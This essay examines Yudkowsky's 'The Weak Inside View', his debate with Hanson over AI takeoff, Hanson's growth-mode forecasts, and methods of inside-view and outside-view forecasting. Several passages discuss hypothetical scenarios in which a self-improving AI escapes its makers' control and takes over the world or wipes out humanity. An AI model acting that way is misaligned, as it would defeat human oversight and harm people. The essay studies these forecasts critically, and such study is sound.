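# Yudkowsky's "The Weak Inside View" and how to forecast an AI takeoff that has no precedent

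## Inside views, outside views and Hanson's forecast from past growth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, posted the essay *The Weak Inside View* on the blog Overcoming Bias on 18 November 2008. He argued that some events are too new to forecast from past cases, and that the best one can do is reason about their causes and accept loose, qualitative conclusions. He was answering Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who had projected the next great jump in economic growth from the statistics of earlier jumps.

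Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what would happen once AI reached roughly human ability. Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI designs better AI, which then designs still better AI. He credits the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, at whatever speed. In the extreme case, called local takeoff or "FOOM", a single AI system gets there within weeks or hours and far surpasses the rest of the world. The two argued over local takeoff on the blog for several weeks, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later published their posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

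### Where the two views come from

The terms "inside view" and "outside view" come from psychology. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past. Someone who takes the inside view of a project forecasts by thinking through its details and causes. Someone who takes the outside view sets those details aside and consults the record of a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases.

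Kahneman learned the difference between the inside and outside views from a bad forecast of his own, a story Yudkowsky reprinted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* (2007). In 1976 Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year of work, he asked everyone to write down how long a complete draft would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how other teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He also thought Kahneman's team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

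Experiments support the story. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) studied the habit of believing that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. The term "planning fallacy" comes from a 1979 paper by Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5, even excluding four who had still not submitted two semesters later. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as possible, they guessed 48.6 days, which was still too few.

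In a further study, students thought aloud while they made a forecast. About three quarters of what they said concerned the future course of the task, and only 7% concerned their past experience. When the researchers had students connect past experience to the new task, the optimism disappeared. Forecasts from the inside view still ranked the students fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times for the theses, but they were badly wrong about how long the work would take.

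Yudkowsky knew this work and recommended its remedy. In *Planning Fallacy* (2007) he described a study in which students gave dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish a project. Only 13%, 19% and 45% of them had finished by those dates. In another experiment, people who first described in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who simply gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so the extra detail had made the forecast worse. Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which was also when they said they had finished previous essays. Yudkowsky advised asking how long similar projects had taken and believing the answer.

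He said that advice applied only when the new project was broadly similar to a set of earlier ones. Theses, essays and shopping trips easily meet this condition. He and Hanson already disagreed about whether the arrival of advanced AI meets it.

### The exchange of October 2005

They had first argued the point on the Extropy mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology, while discussing Kahneman and Lovallo's paper. On 11 October 2005 Yudkowsky wrote that no past situation was similar enough to AI to permit an outside view. He said an outside view needs data that are close to independent and identically distributed, meaning that each case, including the new one, should be like another toss of the same coin. He concluded that nobody could use this method to predict when AI would arrive.

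Hanson replied that Kahneman and Lovallo had set no such requirement. He proposed a reference class for even the hardest case, made up of all predictions of events that the predictor said were unlike anything that existed. One could count how often these events happened and how long they took. That would give an estimate for AI even if one knew nothing else about it, and a statistician could refine the estimate by adding other features of the predictions.

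The proposal is clever because it makes the claim of uniqueness the feature that the cases share. Yudkowsky (2005) rejected it the next day in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. He objected that Hanson had a fair idea of what the data would look like when he picked the class, and asked why he shouldn't instead take all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. There was also no ready-made list of the cases to look up. Whoever compiled one would have to decide what counted, and would probably recall famous successes or famous failures depending on the thesis he wanted to support. Yudkowsky thought a genuine outside view was one where you could open a statistical paper or ask an expert what happened "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing".

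Hanson (2005) replied a few hours later by quoting Kahneman and Lovallo. They had asked only that the forecaster treat the problem "as an instance of a broader category", and had warned that people will call a significant decision unique even when useful statistics are available. Hanson added that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on it, much as simple linear formulas often beat expert intuition.

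Hanson and Yudkowsky both had a point, but neither had the evidence to settle the matter. Hanson did not supply the count that he proposed. The findings he relied on came largely from tasks that people perform repeatedly, and the dispute was over whether those findings apply to a task nobody has performed. Yudkowsky left Hanson with no rule to apply, because he declined to say what makes a reference class "obvious". He said that any list of criteria would invite people to argue their way around it.

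### Hanson's growth modes

In June 2008 Hanson gave an outside view of the transition to machine intelligence, first in his IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* and then in a blog post of 20 June. He described economic history as a series of growth modes, eras in which the economy, or some earlier counterpart of it, doubles at a roughly steady interval. In the roughly two million years of hunting and gathering, the human population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million, an average of one doubling every quarter of a million years. Farming communities, from about 10,000 years ago, doubled every 900 years or so, some 250 times as fast. Industry cut the doubling time of world output to about 15 years, another 60-fold speedup. Each switch took much less time than the old economy had needed to double once.

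Hanson thought there might have been earlier modes, such as the growth of animal brains, though he called these more speculative. He estimated that another jump of the same kind would speed up growth 60-fold to 250-fold, with the world economy doubling every "week to a month". If the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from trend, and it might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

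Hanson estimated when the next growth mode would begin by counting doublings in earlier modes. The hunting economy had doubled nine times and the farming economy seven times. The industrial economy had already doubled ten times, so by that standard a new mode was overdue. If the industrial economy instead lasts for sixteen doublings, as brain growth did before humans appeared, the next mode should arrive by about 2075.

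Hanson's stated inputs give a doubling time about three times as long as the range he published. Fifteen years is about 780 weeks, and dividing that by 250 and by 60 gives a range from a little over three weeks to thirteen weeks.

The shorter figures have their roots in an older paper, Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). There he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output that reach back two million years. His first model simply added several exponentials together. His preferred model joined each old mode to its successor with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

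C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

x and y are the contributions of the old and new modes, and the power a sets how abruptly growth switches from one to the other. With a = 1 the formula is a plain sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and a value close to zero makes it very slow. The best fit had a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and a = 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. On this reading, the industrial transition is so gradual that it was still under way in 2000, and industry would not overtake the older mode until 2020. The 15-year doubling time that economists observed would then reflect a blend of the two modes, with industry's own doubling time being 6.3 years.

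| Growth mode | Doubling time in the 2008 article | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doubling time in the preferred model of 2000 | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | – | – | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | – | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold | 909 years | about 240-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold | 6.3 years | about 145-fold |

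The change shortens the forecast because the starting figure is smaller and the jump from farming to industry is larger. A period of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing it by each of the three past speed-ups gives Hanson's figures of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks, allowing for rounding. These fall within "a week to a month", but they do not account for the upper end of that range. Dividing 6.3 years by 60 gives about five and a half weeks, so Hanson may have combined the older paper's starting figure with the magazine article's rounder factors. If so, the calculation is not quite consistent, because the factor of 60 assumes a doubling time of 15 years.

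The forecast therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hanson's simple sum of exponentials fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7% for his preferred model. From it he derived possible next doubling times of 0.05 years (under three weeks), 0.1 years, 1 year and 4 years. He also tested both models by fitting them only to data from before 1900 and predicting the world economy's growth over the following century. The simple sum implied 35-fold growth and the preferred model 22-fold, while actual growth was 37-fold. So the model behind the precise forecast of about two weeks did worse on the one test that Hanson reported, although its estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changed when he added the later data. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, the next mode would also have arrived already,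 in 1976 or 1996.

Hanson's forecast of the doubling time changed accordingly. When he announced the work in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he gave a range of one month to four years. The abstract of a later version of the paper has a doubling time "measured in days, not years", and by 2008 the figure was a week to a month. No new transition had occurred between these forecasts. Hanson was extrapolating from two jumps, or three if one counts the step from brain growth to hunting, so his results depended as much on how he drew the curve as on the historical record.

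Some earlier researchers modeled history as one continuous acceleration. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and projected an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Hanson's best fit of that type reached infinity in 2004, with an average error of 10%. Separate growth modes describe the past far better, but Hanson drew only modest conclusions from them. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that it would be foolish either to expect every pattern to continue or to ignore the patterns we see.

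Hanson also looked for an innovation that could cause so large a jump. He settled on machines that could replace human labour, since wages make up about two thirds of all income in rich countries. His favoured route was whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain in fine detail and run a working copy of it on a computer. He thought it unlikely that a single machine would soon improve itself unnoticed for a week and then take over the world. An economy that doubles in weeks would still be a very fast takeoff by most standards, but Hanson expected the speed-up to spread through the whole economy, while Yudkowsky expected it to happen inside one system.

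### Plato and the candle

Yudkowsky (2008) replied within a day with *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue that borrows an argument from Plato's *Phaedo*. The argument is that sleep and waking are opposites and each arises from the other, so life and death, which are also opposites, must arise from each other too. The living must therefore come from the dead, and our souls must exist in Hades. In Yudkowsky's version, Plato defends this argument in the language of modern psychology against a sceptic named Phaecrinon. When Phaecrinon objects that death is different from sleep, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view, and says that every manager of a late software project also pleads that his project is different.

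Phaecrinon replies that Kahneman generalised over cases nearly as alike as tosses of one coin, whereas Plato is generalising across processes with different internal workings. He also points to engineers, who can calculate how an entirely new bridge will behave, or land a craft on the Moon at the first attempt. Plato reasonably answers that we trust engineers because their detailed calculations have succeeded many times before, so we use the outside view to decide when to rely on the inside view. Phaecrinon takes this as an admission that the outside view has a limited domain, and proposes to limit it further.

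His best argument compares death to a candle, which burns down, goes out and does not light itself again the next day. He asks why death should resemble sleep more than a spent candle. Plato finds the likeness to sleep self-evident but Phaecrinon does not, and they cannot settle the matter if each consults only his own reference class. If they argue about what happens inside a living body, they at least disagree about something that observation could test. Phaecrinon admits that reasoning about the insides of a poorly understood process is hard, and says one may draw even a tentative conclusion only when the support is "extremely lopsided".

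Yudkowsky also gave Plato some strong arguments. Phaecrinon believes that even if nobody had ever written a textbook, he could have told in advance that writing one is harder than Christmas shopping. Plato thinks this is hindsight. He says the first textbook author would have reasoned that shops have crowds and traffic while writing is under his own control, and would have promised to finish early. Plato also has the last word, saying that two people who argue about causes may find it easier to agree but may only be agreeing on something foolish.

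Hanson took Plato to represent him and objected. He complained that Yudkowsky had answered him with a parable instead of plainly, and he denied holding Plato's position. He wrote that he had never meant that outside views always win, only that they deserve as much attention as inside views and tend to get less. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had provoked the parable. In his June post, Hanson had told readers to expect excuses for why the next transition would be an exception, which cast suspicion on any counterargument before anyone had made it. Yudkowsky's complaint is fair, because such a warning applies to good and bad reasons alike.

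Yudkowsky then named four differences, each of which he thought was enough to break the analogy between past economic growth and an intelligence explosion: a mind able to rework itself completely, thought at the speed of transistors, manufacturing at the scale of molecules, and minds that design the motives of other minds. Hanson answered that economies have always improved their own means of improvement and that manufacturing has long been growing more precise, so these were continuations of the old system. He agreed that comparisons become less useful as the things compared become less alike, but he saw no sharp point at which they become useless, and he attributed Yudkowsky's belief in one to inexperience with social science. Five months later, in the November essay, Yudkowsky tried to say where that point lies by sorting forecasting problems into three kinds.

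## The argument of the post, premise by premise

Yudkowsky began *The Weak Inside View*, chapter 5 of Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate book, with a conversation the two had at a conference in Oxford. Hanson had suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted recorded growth rates. This surprised Yudkowsky, who had a general account of how processes such as evolution and human thought search for good designs, but had never thought that it ought to produce numbers.

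When he was younger, Yudkowsky made numerical forecasts himself, extending Moore's Law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to the date when computers would match the brain's processing power. He gave this up when he realised he was assuming that an AI would copy the brain's methods. An AI with better methods might need far less hardware, and how much less would depend on how clever its designers were. After that he kept to qualitative predictions. He admitted that his defence of this habit was partly "an argument produced after the conclusion", which is a reason to check it closely.

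### Three kinds of problem

Yudkowsky sorted forecasting problems by what the forecaster knows about their causes. In some problems, every part behaves in a precisely predictable way. Engineers could plot the course of the first Moon rocket before it launched, and they can verify a computer chip before a factory makes it. Yudkowsky called this calculation the strong inside view. It can predict an outcome nobody has seen before because the forecaster already knows how the parts behave.

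Planning problems are more like repeated draws from one barrel, with much the same causes at work each time. Yudkowsky thought the outside view works better for these problems, and he advised forecasters not to adjust the usual spread of results for any reasons they have to think this time will go better.

That leaves problems where the context has changed greatly and different causes are at work. Forecasters have neither parts they understand exactly nor similar cases to compare, so they end up arguing about which cases count as similar. Yudkowsky thought the best they could do was to picture the causal process and draw "loose, qualitative conclusions", an approach he called the weak inside view. He thought they should do this only on questions where the considerations fall heavily on one side, which he called lopsided support.

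Yudkowsky (2013) gave an example in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that helps separate the strong version from the weak one. In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, at the University of Chicago. Fermi had calculated that the reaction could sustain itself once the pile had between 56 and 57 layers. He held it back with rods that absorb neutrons, then drew one rod out in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off. Before the last step he announced that this time the count would keep climbing, and it did, doubling every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

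Fermi knew the readings would not level off again because he understood uranium atoms. Anyone who had only extended the earlier readings would have expected another plateau. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody understands the range of possible minds nearly as well as Fermi understood uranium, so nobody can similarly calculate when an AI's self-improvement would take off. One can still hope to answer the rougher question of whether it would sustain itself at all.

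### Four premises and a rule about levels

Yudkowsky did not set his argument out formally, but it comes down to four premises:

1. A trend is only as stable as its causal generator, meaning the process that produces it.
2. Superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, would replace the causal generator of technological progress, which has so far been human thought.
3. Past cases therefore lose their authority as a guide to what happens next.
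4. Causal reasoning can still settle a question about what happens next, provided the support is lopsided.

The first premise rests on a rule that Yudkowsky offered when Hanson kept asking what he meant by calling some reasoning "deep" and some "surface". He said he worried when people carried "a level N feature across a shift in level N − 1 causes". Level N is the observed pattern, and level N − 1 is whatever produces it. For computer chips, level N is the steady doubling of transistors, and level N − 1 includes the engineers and how fast they think. Surface extrapolation means extending the pattern without saying what produces it or whether that will change. By this rule, a trend that was safe to extend can become unsafe to extend when its causes change.

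The rule identifies when to distrust a trend, but it doesn't imply that other trends will last. Yudkowsky pointed out in November 2008 that property prices had risen for a long time and then fallen, without any great change in how the property market works. In 2013 he added that the speed at which processors carry out sequential steps had stopped following its old exponential in 2004, although human engineers were still designing the chips and adding transistors on schedule.

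### Moore's Law extended twice

Yudkowsky said he would not bet against someone in 2008 who extended Moore's Law to 2015. The trend had been reasonably steady, and he saw no coming change in its causes. The forecast was sensible, though the trend could still fail, which he thought was more likely than finding Mercury in the orbit of Mars one morning.

Someone might extend the same line for another sixty years, past the arrival of superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought the inventor Ray Kurzweil was doing this, because Kurzweil's graphs ran well beyond the point where $1,000 buys a billion times the computing power of a human brain. The longer line would be as reliable as the shorter one if Moore's Law were a basic law of physics, but it is less reliable if the law's pace depends on how fast engineers think, because by then the engineers will have been replaced.

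Yudkowsky then imagined replacing the engineers with better-designed minds running a million times as fast. He said that however long Moore's Law had held, progress ought to speed up, because all the statistics behind the law came from the work of humans whose neurons ran at the same speed. He would be "downright indignant" if a superintelligence made slower progress than human engineers.

In 2013 Yudkowsky explained where the factor of a million came from. Neurons fire between 2 and 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so physics allows much faster thought. A mind running a million times faster would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and the thinking of all the years from Socrates' birth to Alan Turing's death in about 21 hours. He asked whether anyone still believed such minds would need eighteen months to produce the next generation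 of chips.

He also worked out what happens if one extends the trend just as naively in the other direction. Suppose researchers of constant speed double computing speed every 18 months, and then start running on the computers they design. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after takes 9, the one after that 4.5, and the speed becomes infinite after 36 months. In continuous form, let s be the time that the researchers experience, t calendar time and v computing speed:

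v = e^s and ds/dt = v, so v = 1/(c − t)

The constant c depends on the starting speed, and v becomes infinite when t reaches c. If the researchers upgrade continuously instead of waiting for each doubling to finish, the same 18-month doubling time makes v infinite in about 26 months. Yudkowsky did not believe such figures, but he thought they contained a hint about the direction of change, and that the old Moore's Law set a lower limit on the speed of the new one.

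The claim in the 2008 essay is just as modest. Yudkowsky said that things should speed up, but not that a doubling time should halve. He did not say that growth would remain exponential, and he allowed that computing power might shoot up to the limits of physics and then stop for good. He doubted that even a perfect reasoner could say in advance how long an AI would take to solve a given problem, since that may depend on solutions nobody has explored. This caution makes the prediction hard to refute, because a 10% speed-up and a ten-thousand-fold one would both fulfil it.

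### Who decides that a case is new?

If forecasters could reject the outside view just by saying that their case is different, the late project managers in Yudkowsky's dialogue could always do so. Yudkowsky's best answer to this problem is in a later post. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) imagines a student who planned to finish three assignments about ten days early and finished them one or two days early. The student now promises to finish the next one eight days early and starts to explain why this time will be different. Yudkowsky would offer the student a bet, because the past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other, and much the same causes probably affect all of them.

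One can test whether a case is novel by asking whether it differs more from the old cases than they differ from one another. The student's next assignment is not novel in this sense, but Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI plainly was. He saw a warning sign in the fact that people who took an outside view of it kept choosing different reference classes. Kurzweil had used Moore's Law, while Hanson had used the growth modes.

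The test works well for homework, but it gives a less clear answer for Hanson's growth modes. Animal brains, hunting, farming and industry are already very unlike one another. If a pattern has held through three such transitions, perhaps we can place some trust in it for a fourth. Moore's Law raises a similar difficulty. By 2013 the largest desktop processors had more than two billion transistors, and engineers could not have designed them without computers. Part of the causal generator had already changed from human to machine, yet the trend had continued.

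One reply, from Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, is that brains of essentially the same design have produced all the technological progress in known history. Farming and industry changed how people used their brains but not the brains themselves. This answers the objection for those two transitions, and for chip design too if the engineers' thinking still determined the rate of progress. It works less well for the growth of animal brains.

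The reply also shows that the argument depends heavily on the second premise, because calling AI a new kind of case requires already believing that the individual mind is the cause that matters most. Hanson traced innovation largely to thousands of small insights that build up in a large community. Someone who agrees with him could say that AI adds members to that community without changing the process that generates innovation. The test for novelty therefore can't be neutral between the two sides, because which differences count depends on one's causal theory.

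Yudkowsky and Hanson were closer on the third premise than the essay suggests. Yudkowsky ended by asking Hanson how surprised he would be if the sequence of growth modes failed to continue. Hanson put the chance at between a quarter and a half, and said it would give him only "one or two bits of surprise". He had never given the past record the authority that Yudkowsky disputes in the third premise. He asked Yudkowsky to show the causal analysis that led him to expect a single machine suddenly able to take over the world, which is a much stronger conclusion than a general speed-up.

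### How lopsided is lopsided enough?

Yudkowsky gave no threshold for how large a change must be to support a prediction. In the essay, he relies only on how indignant he would feel if he turned out to be wrong. He chose an example, a million-fold change in the speed of thought, that is extreme enough for most readers to share his reaction and for few to need a threshold. Smaller changes, or questions involving several causes with opposing effects, would be much harder to judge.

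Yudkowsky's later note to the 2013 paper suggests a better standard. He wrote that strong evidence is the kind one almost never finds on more than one side of an argument. A forecaster should therefore look for a similarly strong consideration on the other side, and trust the conclusion only if there isn't one. In his own case for a speed-up, Yudkowsky argued that extra computing power could be used for more minds, larger minds, faster minds or better-designed ones. He expected most from better designs and least from greater numbers, but he thought that larger, faster and better-designed minds would all speed up progress.

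A problem with this standard is that the same person lists the considerations and judges their balance. The overconfident students in the planning studies had also looked ahead and seen little that could go wrong. Forecasters usually correct for this by checking how often such judgments have been right. Yudkowsky wanted a record of cases where surface extrapolation had clashed with lopsided causal reasoning, but he couldn't think of any such case, though he added that perhaps he just didn't know enough history. Fermi's reactor comes close, but Fermi had an exact theory of what was happening inside it.

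### Could a bottleneck defeat the fast engineers?

Engineers have to wait for factories to make parts and for experiments to finish, and a mind that thinks a million times faster would still have to wait. If thinking takes nine tenths of the time on a project and waiting takes the other tenth, even infinitely fast thought would make the project only ten times as fast. If waiting takes half the time, the project could become at most twice as fast.

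Responding to this objection in 2013, Yudkowsky agreed that faster thinking would do little for high-energy physics, which depends on building particle accelerators. He said that doubling the speed of astronomers would only make them "twice as frustrated about telescope time". He put theoretical mathematics at the other extreme, since progress there depended on thought alone. He believed that most research is closer to mathematics, because most laboratories close at night. If equipment were the scarce resource, laboratories would run it around the clock, as astronomers and particle physicists do.

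He also expected a sensible AI to spend its resources on whatever was holding it back. Nobody has had much reason to build very fast laboratory equipment while slow human brains run it. But he conceded that new instruments take much longer to make than new algorithms, and that this delay could prevent an explosion over very short periods. He compared the AI to a high-speed civilisation in a box with a slow internet connection. Such a civilisation would try hard to find faster ways to act on the world, and he guessed that the delay would not seem long to people outside. By then he no longer expected Moore's Law to matter much to an intelligence explosion, partly because chip factories are slow to build.

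The conclusion of the engineer example holds despite the objection, but only because Yudkowsky claimed so little. Faster thought would hardly make the engineers finish later. But a bottleneck could reduce a million-fold gain in thinking speed to a tenfold gain in progress, and the weak inside view gives no way to predict how large the gain in progress would be.

### The Lucas critique

In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky restated his case using a well-known argument from economics. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship called the Phillips curve. It seemed that governments could get more jobs by accepting more inflation. But the pattern came from a time when the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, was trying to keep inflation moderate. When it stopped doing so to push unemployment lower, employers and workers came to expect continuing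 inflation and planned for it. The curve shifted, and by the mid-1970s the country had both high inflation and high unemployment.

The Phillips curve depended on what people expected, and their expectations depended on the central bank's policy, so nobody could use the curve to predict the effects of a new policy. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas drew the general lesson that economists should model the things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences, the available technology and the limits on resources. Economists say that such a model has microfoundations.

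Yudkowsky compares Moore's Law to the Phillips curve, and handing research over to AI to the change of policy. The difficulty of making better chips, meaning the amount of knowledge each generation requires, might stay the same after the handover. He had once asked Kurzweil why his graph continued unchanged after machines became far more intelligent than people. Kurzweil answered that the trend would continue because of these machines, and seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve just as fast as the machines got smarter. Yudkowsky thought this would be a strange coincidence, because the difficulty would have to rise steeply at exactly the moment when AIs took over the research.

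The comparison supports the first three premises well, because it is a real case of a reliable trend that broke when its causes changed, but it supports the fourth less strongly. Lucas's argument shows that an old curve may shift, but economists needed a theory of expectations to predict the direction. Yudkowsky similarly needs a theory of research, and his relies on quantities such as "knowledge" and "difficulty" that nobody has measured. He had an imaginary critic raise this objection, and he conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

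He proposed stating such theories precisely enough for past observations to refute them. In computer chess, for example, the program Deep Rybka 3 had a rating of 3,202, about 500 points above IBM's Deep Blue, and ran on about a fifth of the computing power. A graph of chess ratings over time would not show why programs improved. A model with separate terms for hardware and for the programmers' work would show that better software was responsible, and it could help predict what would happen if the programmers themselves changed.

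### Easy and hard calls

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky returned to the question of what one can predict. The book argues that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity, and its introduction is called "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". A review by Quirk, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes the examples they used to explain the distinction. It is easy to predict that your lottery ticket will lose, though not which numbers will come up, and that an ice cube will melt in hot water, though not where each molecule will go.

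The date when dangerous AI arrives is a hard call. In another supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Yudkowsky and Soares recalled that the physicist Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have predicted that the first bomb would be ready in six years. They also noted that users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, but in 2033 when asked two years later. The book includes a detailed story of an AI takeover, but in *Resources for Part II* they said that it was not a prediction. The whole story might be very unlikely even if each step is plausible, but many different paths could lead to the same end.

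In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's method is recognisably the one he used in 2008. He still declined to give dates or describe the exact course of events, and still claimed to know the general direction. But he now claimed to know much more. His 2008 example was that much faster engineers would speed up progress. *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the book's one easy call as the prediction that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. Quirk found that the book also describes human extinction by such an AI as an easy call.

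The lottery and ice cube examples show that an outcome can be predictable when the path to it is not, but it takes a separate argument to show that AI is such a case. We know that a ticket will lose because we know the odds, and we know that ice melts from well-tested physics and long experience. In the terms of the 2008 post, a strong inside view or a good outside view supports these predictions. Predictions about superintelligence have neither and must rest on causal argument alone, so the examples make them look safer than they are.

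Quirk thought the comparison with physics implied a degree of certainty close to that of a natural law. He was a sympathetic reader who agreed that artificial minds will eventually far exceed human ones and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. He was less persuaded that it would certainly choose to, or that it would not serve the people who made it. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that easy calls can fail. In their last chapter they mention Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her.

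## Hanson's replies and the question of what counts as a similar case

In his comment under *The Weak Inside View*, which Hanson and Yudkowsky include in their debate book, Hanson converted his chance of a quarter to a half that the growth series would break into one or two bits of surprise. In information theory, the surprise of an event with probability p, measured in bits, is

surprise = −log₂(p)

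An event with a 1/2 chance of happening carries one bit of surprise, and an event with a 1/4 chance carries two. If the series broke, Hanson would be no more surprised than someone who tossed a coin twice and got two heads.

Hanson was much more confident that a single machine would not suddenly take over. In *Setting the Stage*, posted the same day, he called this his largest disagreement with Yudkowsky. He described a case in which one AI, written by programmers rather than copied from a human brain, goes without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance of this below 1% and said that Yudkowsky seemed to put it above 10%.

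Hanson's figures also show why a break in the growth series would not have moved him far towards Yudkowsky. If the series has at least a 25% chance of breaking, and a sudden takeover has less than a 1% chance, then the chance that a break would be a sudden takeover is less than 4%.

Hanson believed that he and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that both regarded long-term trends as suggestive but weak evidence. He attributed their remaining disagreement to the abstractions each relied on. His own came from economists who study growth, while Yudkowsky had developed his himself and few others had adopted them. When Yudkowsky objected that the intelligence explosion was not his own idea, Hanson replied that earlier accounts were vague compared with the detail growth economists usually provide.

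### The hammer

An abstraction is a description that drops some details to bring out others, so it determines which cases count as alike. Yudkowsky had contrasted "surface" likenesses with deeper causes since June 2008, when he posted *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*. A commenter on that post objected that a likeness that seems superficial to one person may seem structural to another who knows the right abstractions.

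Hanson developed this objection in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* on 19 November with the example of a hammer. The energy a hammer delivers depends on its length, the mass of its head and how much it bends. To see that it is dangerous to hold up in a lightning storm, one needs to know only that it is long and conducts electricity. Its volume and mass determine how hard it is to carry in a tool kit, and its texture and colour determine how it would look on a wall.

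Suppose someone compares the hammer to a mask because their textures and colours are similar. The comparison is superficial if he wants to know how easily he can carry the hammer, but right if he wants to hang it up as decoration. Hanson concluded that no feature is deep or shallow in itself, and that one should ask which abstraction suits the question.

Hanson thought growth economics had suitable concepts for analyzing the creation of machine minds. In its terms, Yudkowsky was describing a largely self-contained system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge, and which grows faster because of a new feedback. Thousands of researchers had spent decades testing ideas about such systems.

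Hanson had already tried a comparison of this kind, using the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team build computer tools and use them to build better tools. His team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson asked why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, should take over the world by improving its own tools when Engelbart's team had come nowhere near doing so.

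### Where the groupings come from

Yudkowsky found the comparison with Engelbart "flabbergasting". He replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that an abstraction is an instruction to group certain things together when making predictions. Anyone who uses the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI has therefore already made most of the argument that they will behave alike.

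He distinguished two ways of drawing such a boundary. One is to predict that Socrates will die after drinking hemlock based on the deaths of other people who drank it. The other is to work out from chemistry that a poison in hemlock will stop his nerves from controlling his muscles, which can be done even if nobody has ever seen this happen. The second prediction still draws on past experience, but of how molecules behave.

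Yudkowsky thought Hanson's example relied on causal reasoning. Hanson had said that volume and mass determine how burdensome a hammer is to carry. But a thin pin ten feet long has little of either and would be a nuisance in any tool kit, so shape matters too. People see this at once because they imagine trying to pack the pin. Yudkowsky argued that grouping farming with self-improving AI likewise rests on a causal judgement about what matters in both, which makes it a weak inside view even if the forecaster then takes statistics from the group.

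The point applies equally to Yudkowsky's own grouping, which rests on his view that individual minds matter most.

 

Hanson answered that everything is new to us at some point, and that we always make sense of new things with abstractions we collected from old ones.

### Testing ideas close to home

In *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson proposed a way to choose between abstractions. He argued that new theories are very easy to invent, so we should test them on familiar matters before applying them to remote ones. For example, an astronomer who explains the great voids in the distant universe with a new kind of matter should first ask where he could find or make some of it nearby.

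Yudkowsky asked how someone applying this rule would have forecast the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas testable beforehand. Hanson conceded that some imaginable observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. His rule keeps forecasters from relying on untested theories, but it can leave them with nothing useful to say about the largest changes.

In *Underconstrained Abstractions*, Yudkowsky added that several abstractions can pass the same test. The record of Moore's Law fits at least three ideas: that computing power grows with time, that it grows with investment, and that it grows with the amount of thinking researchers do. These ideas lead to different predictions about what happens when the researchers are computers.

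He found a similar problem in growth economics. One well-known model assumes that people make new ideas by combining old ones, so that N ideas taken three at a time give

N! / (3! × (N − 3)!)

possible combinations. A hundred ideas would give 161,700. But the model's results depend only on there being more ideas than people to explore them, and any other theory with that feature would fit the data equally well. The model's success is therefore no evidence that its account of where ideas come from is true.

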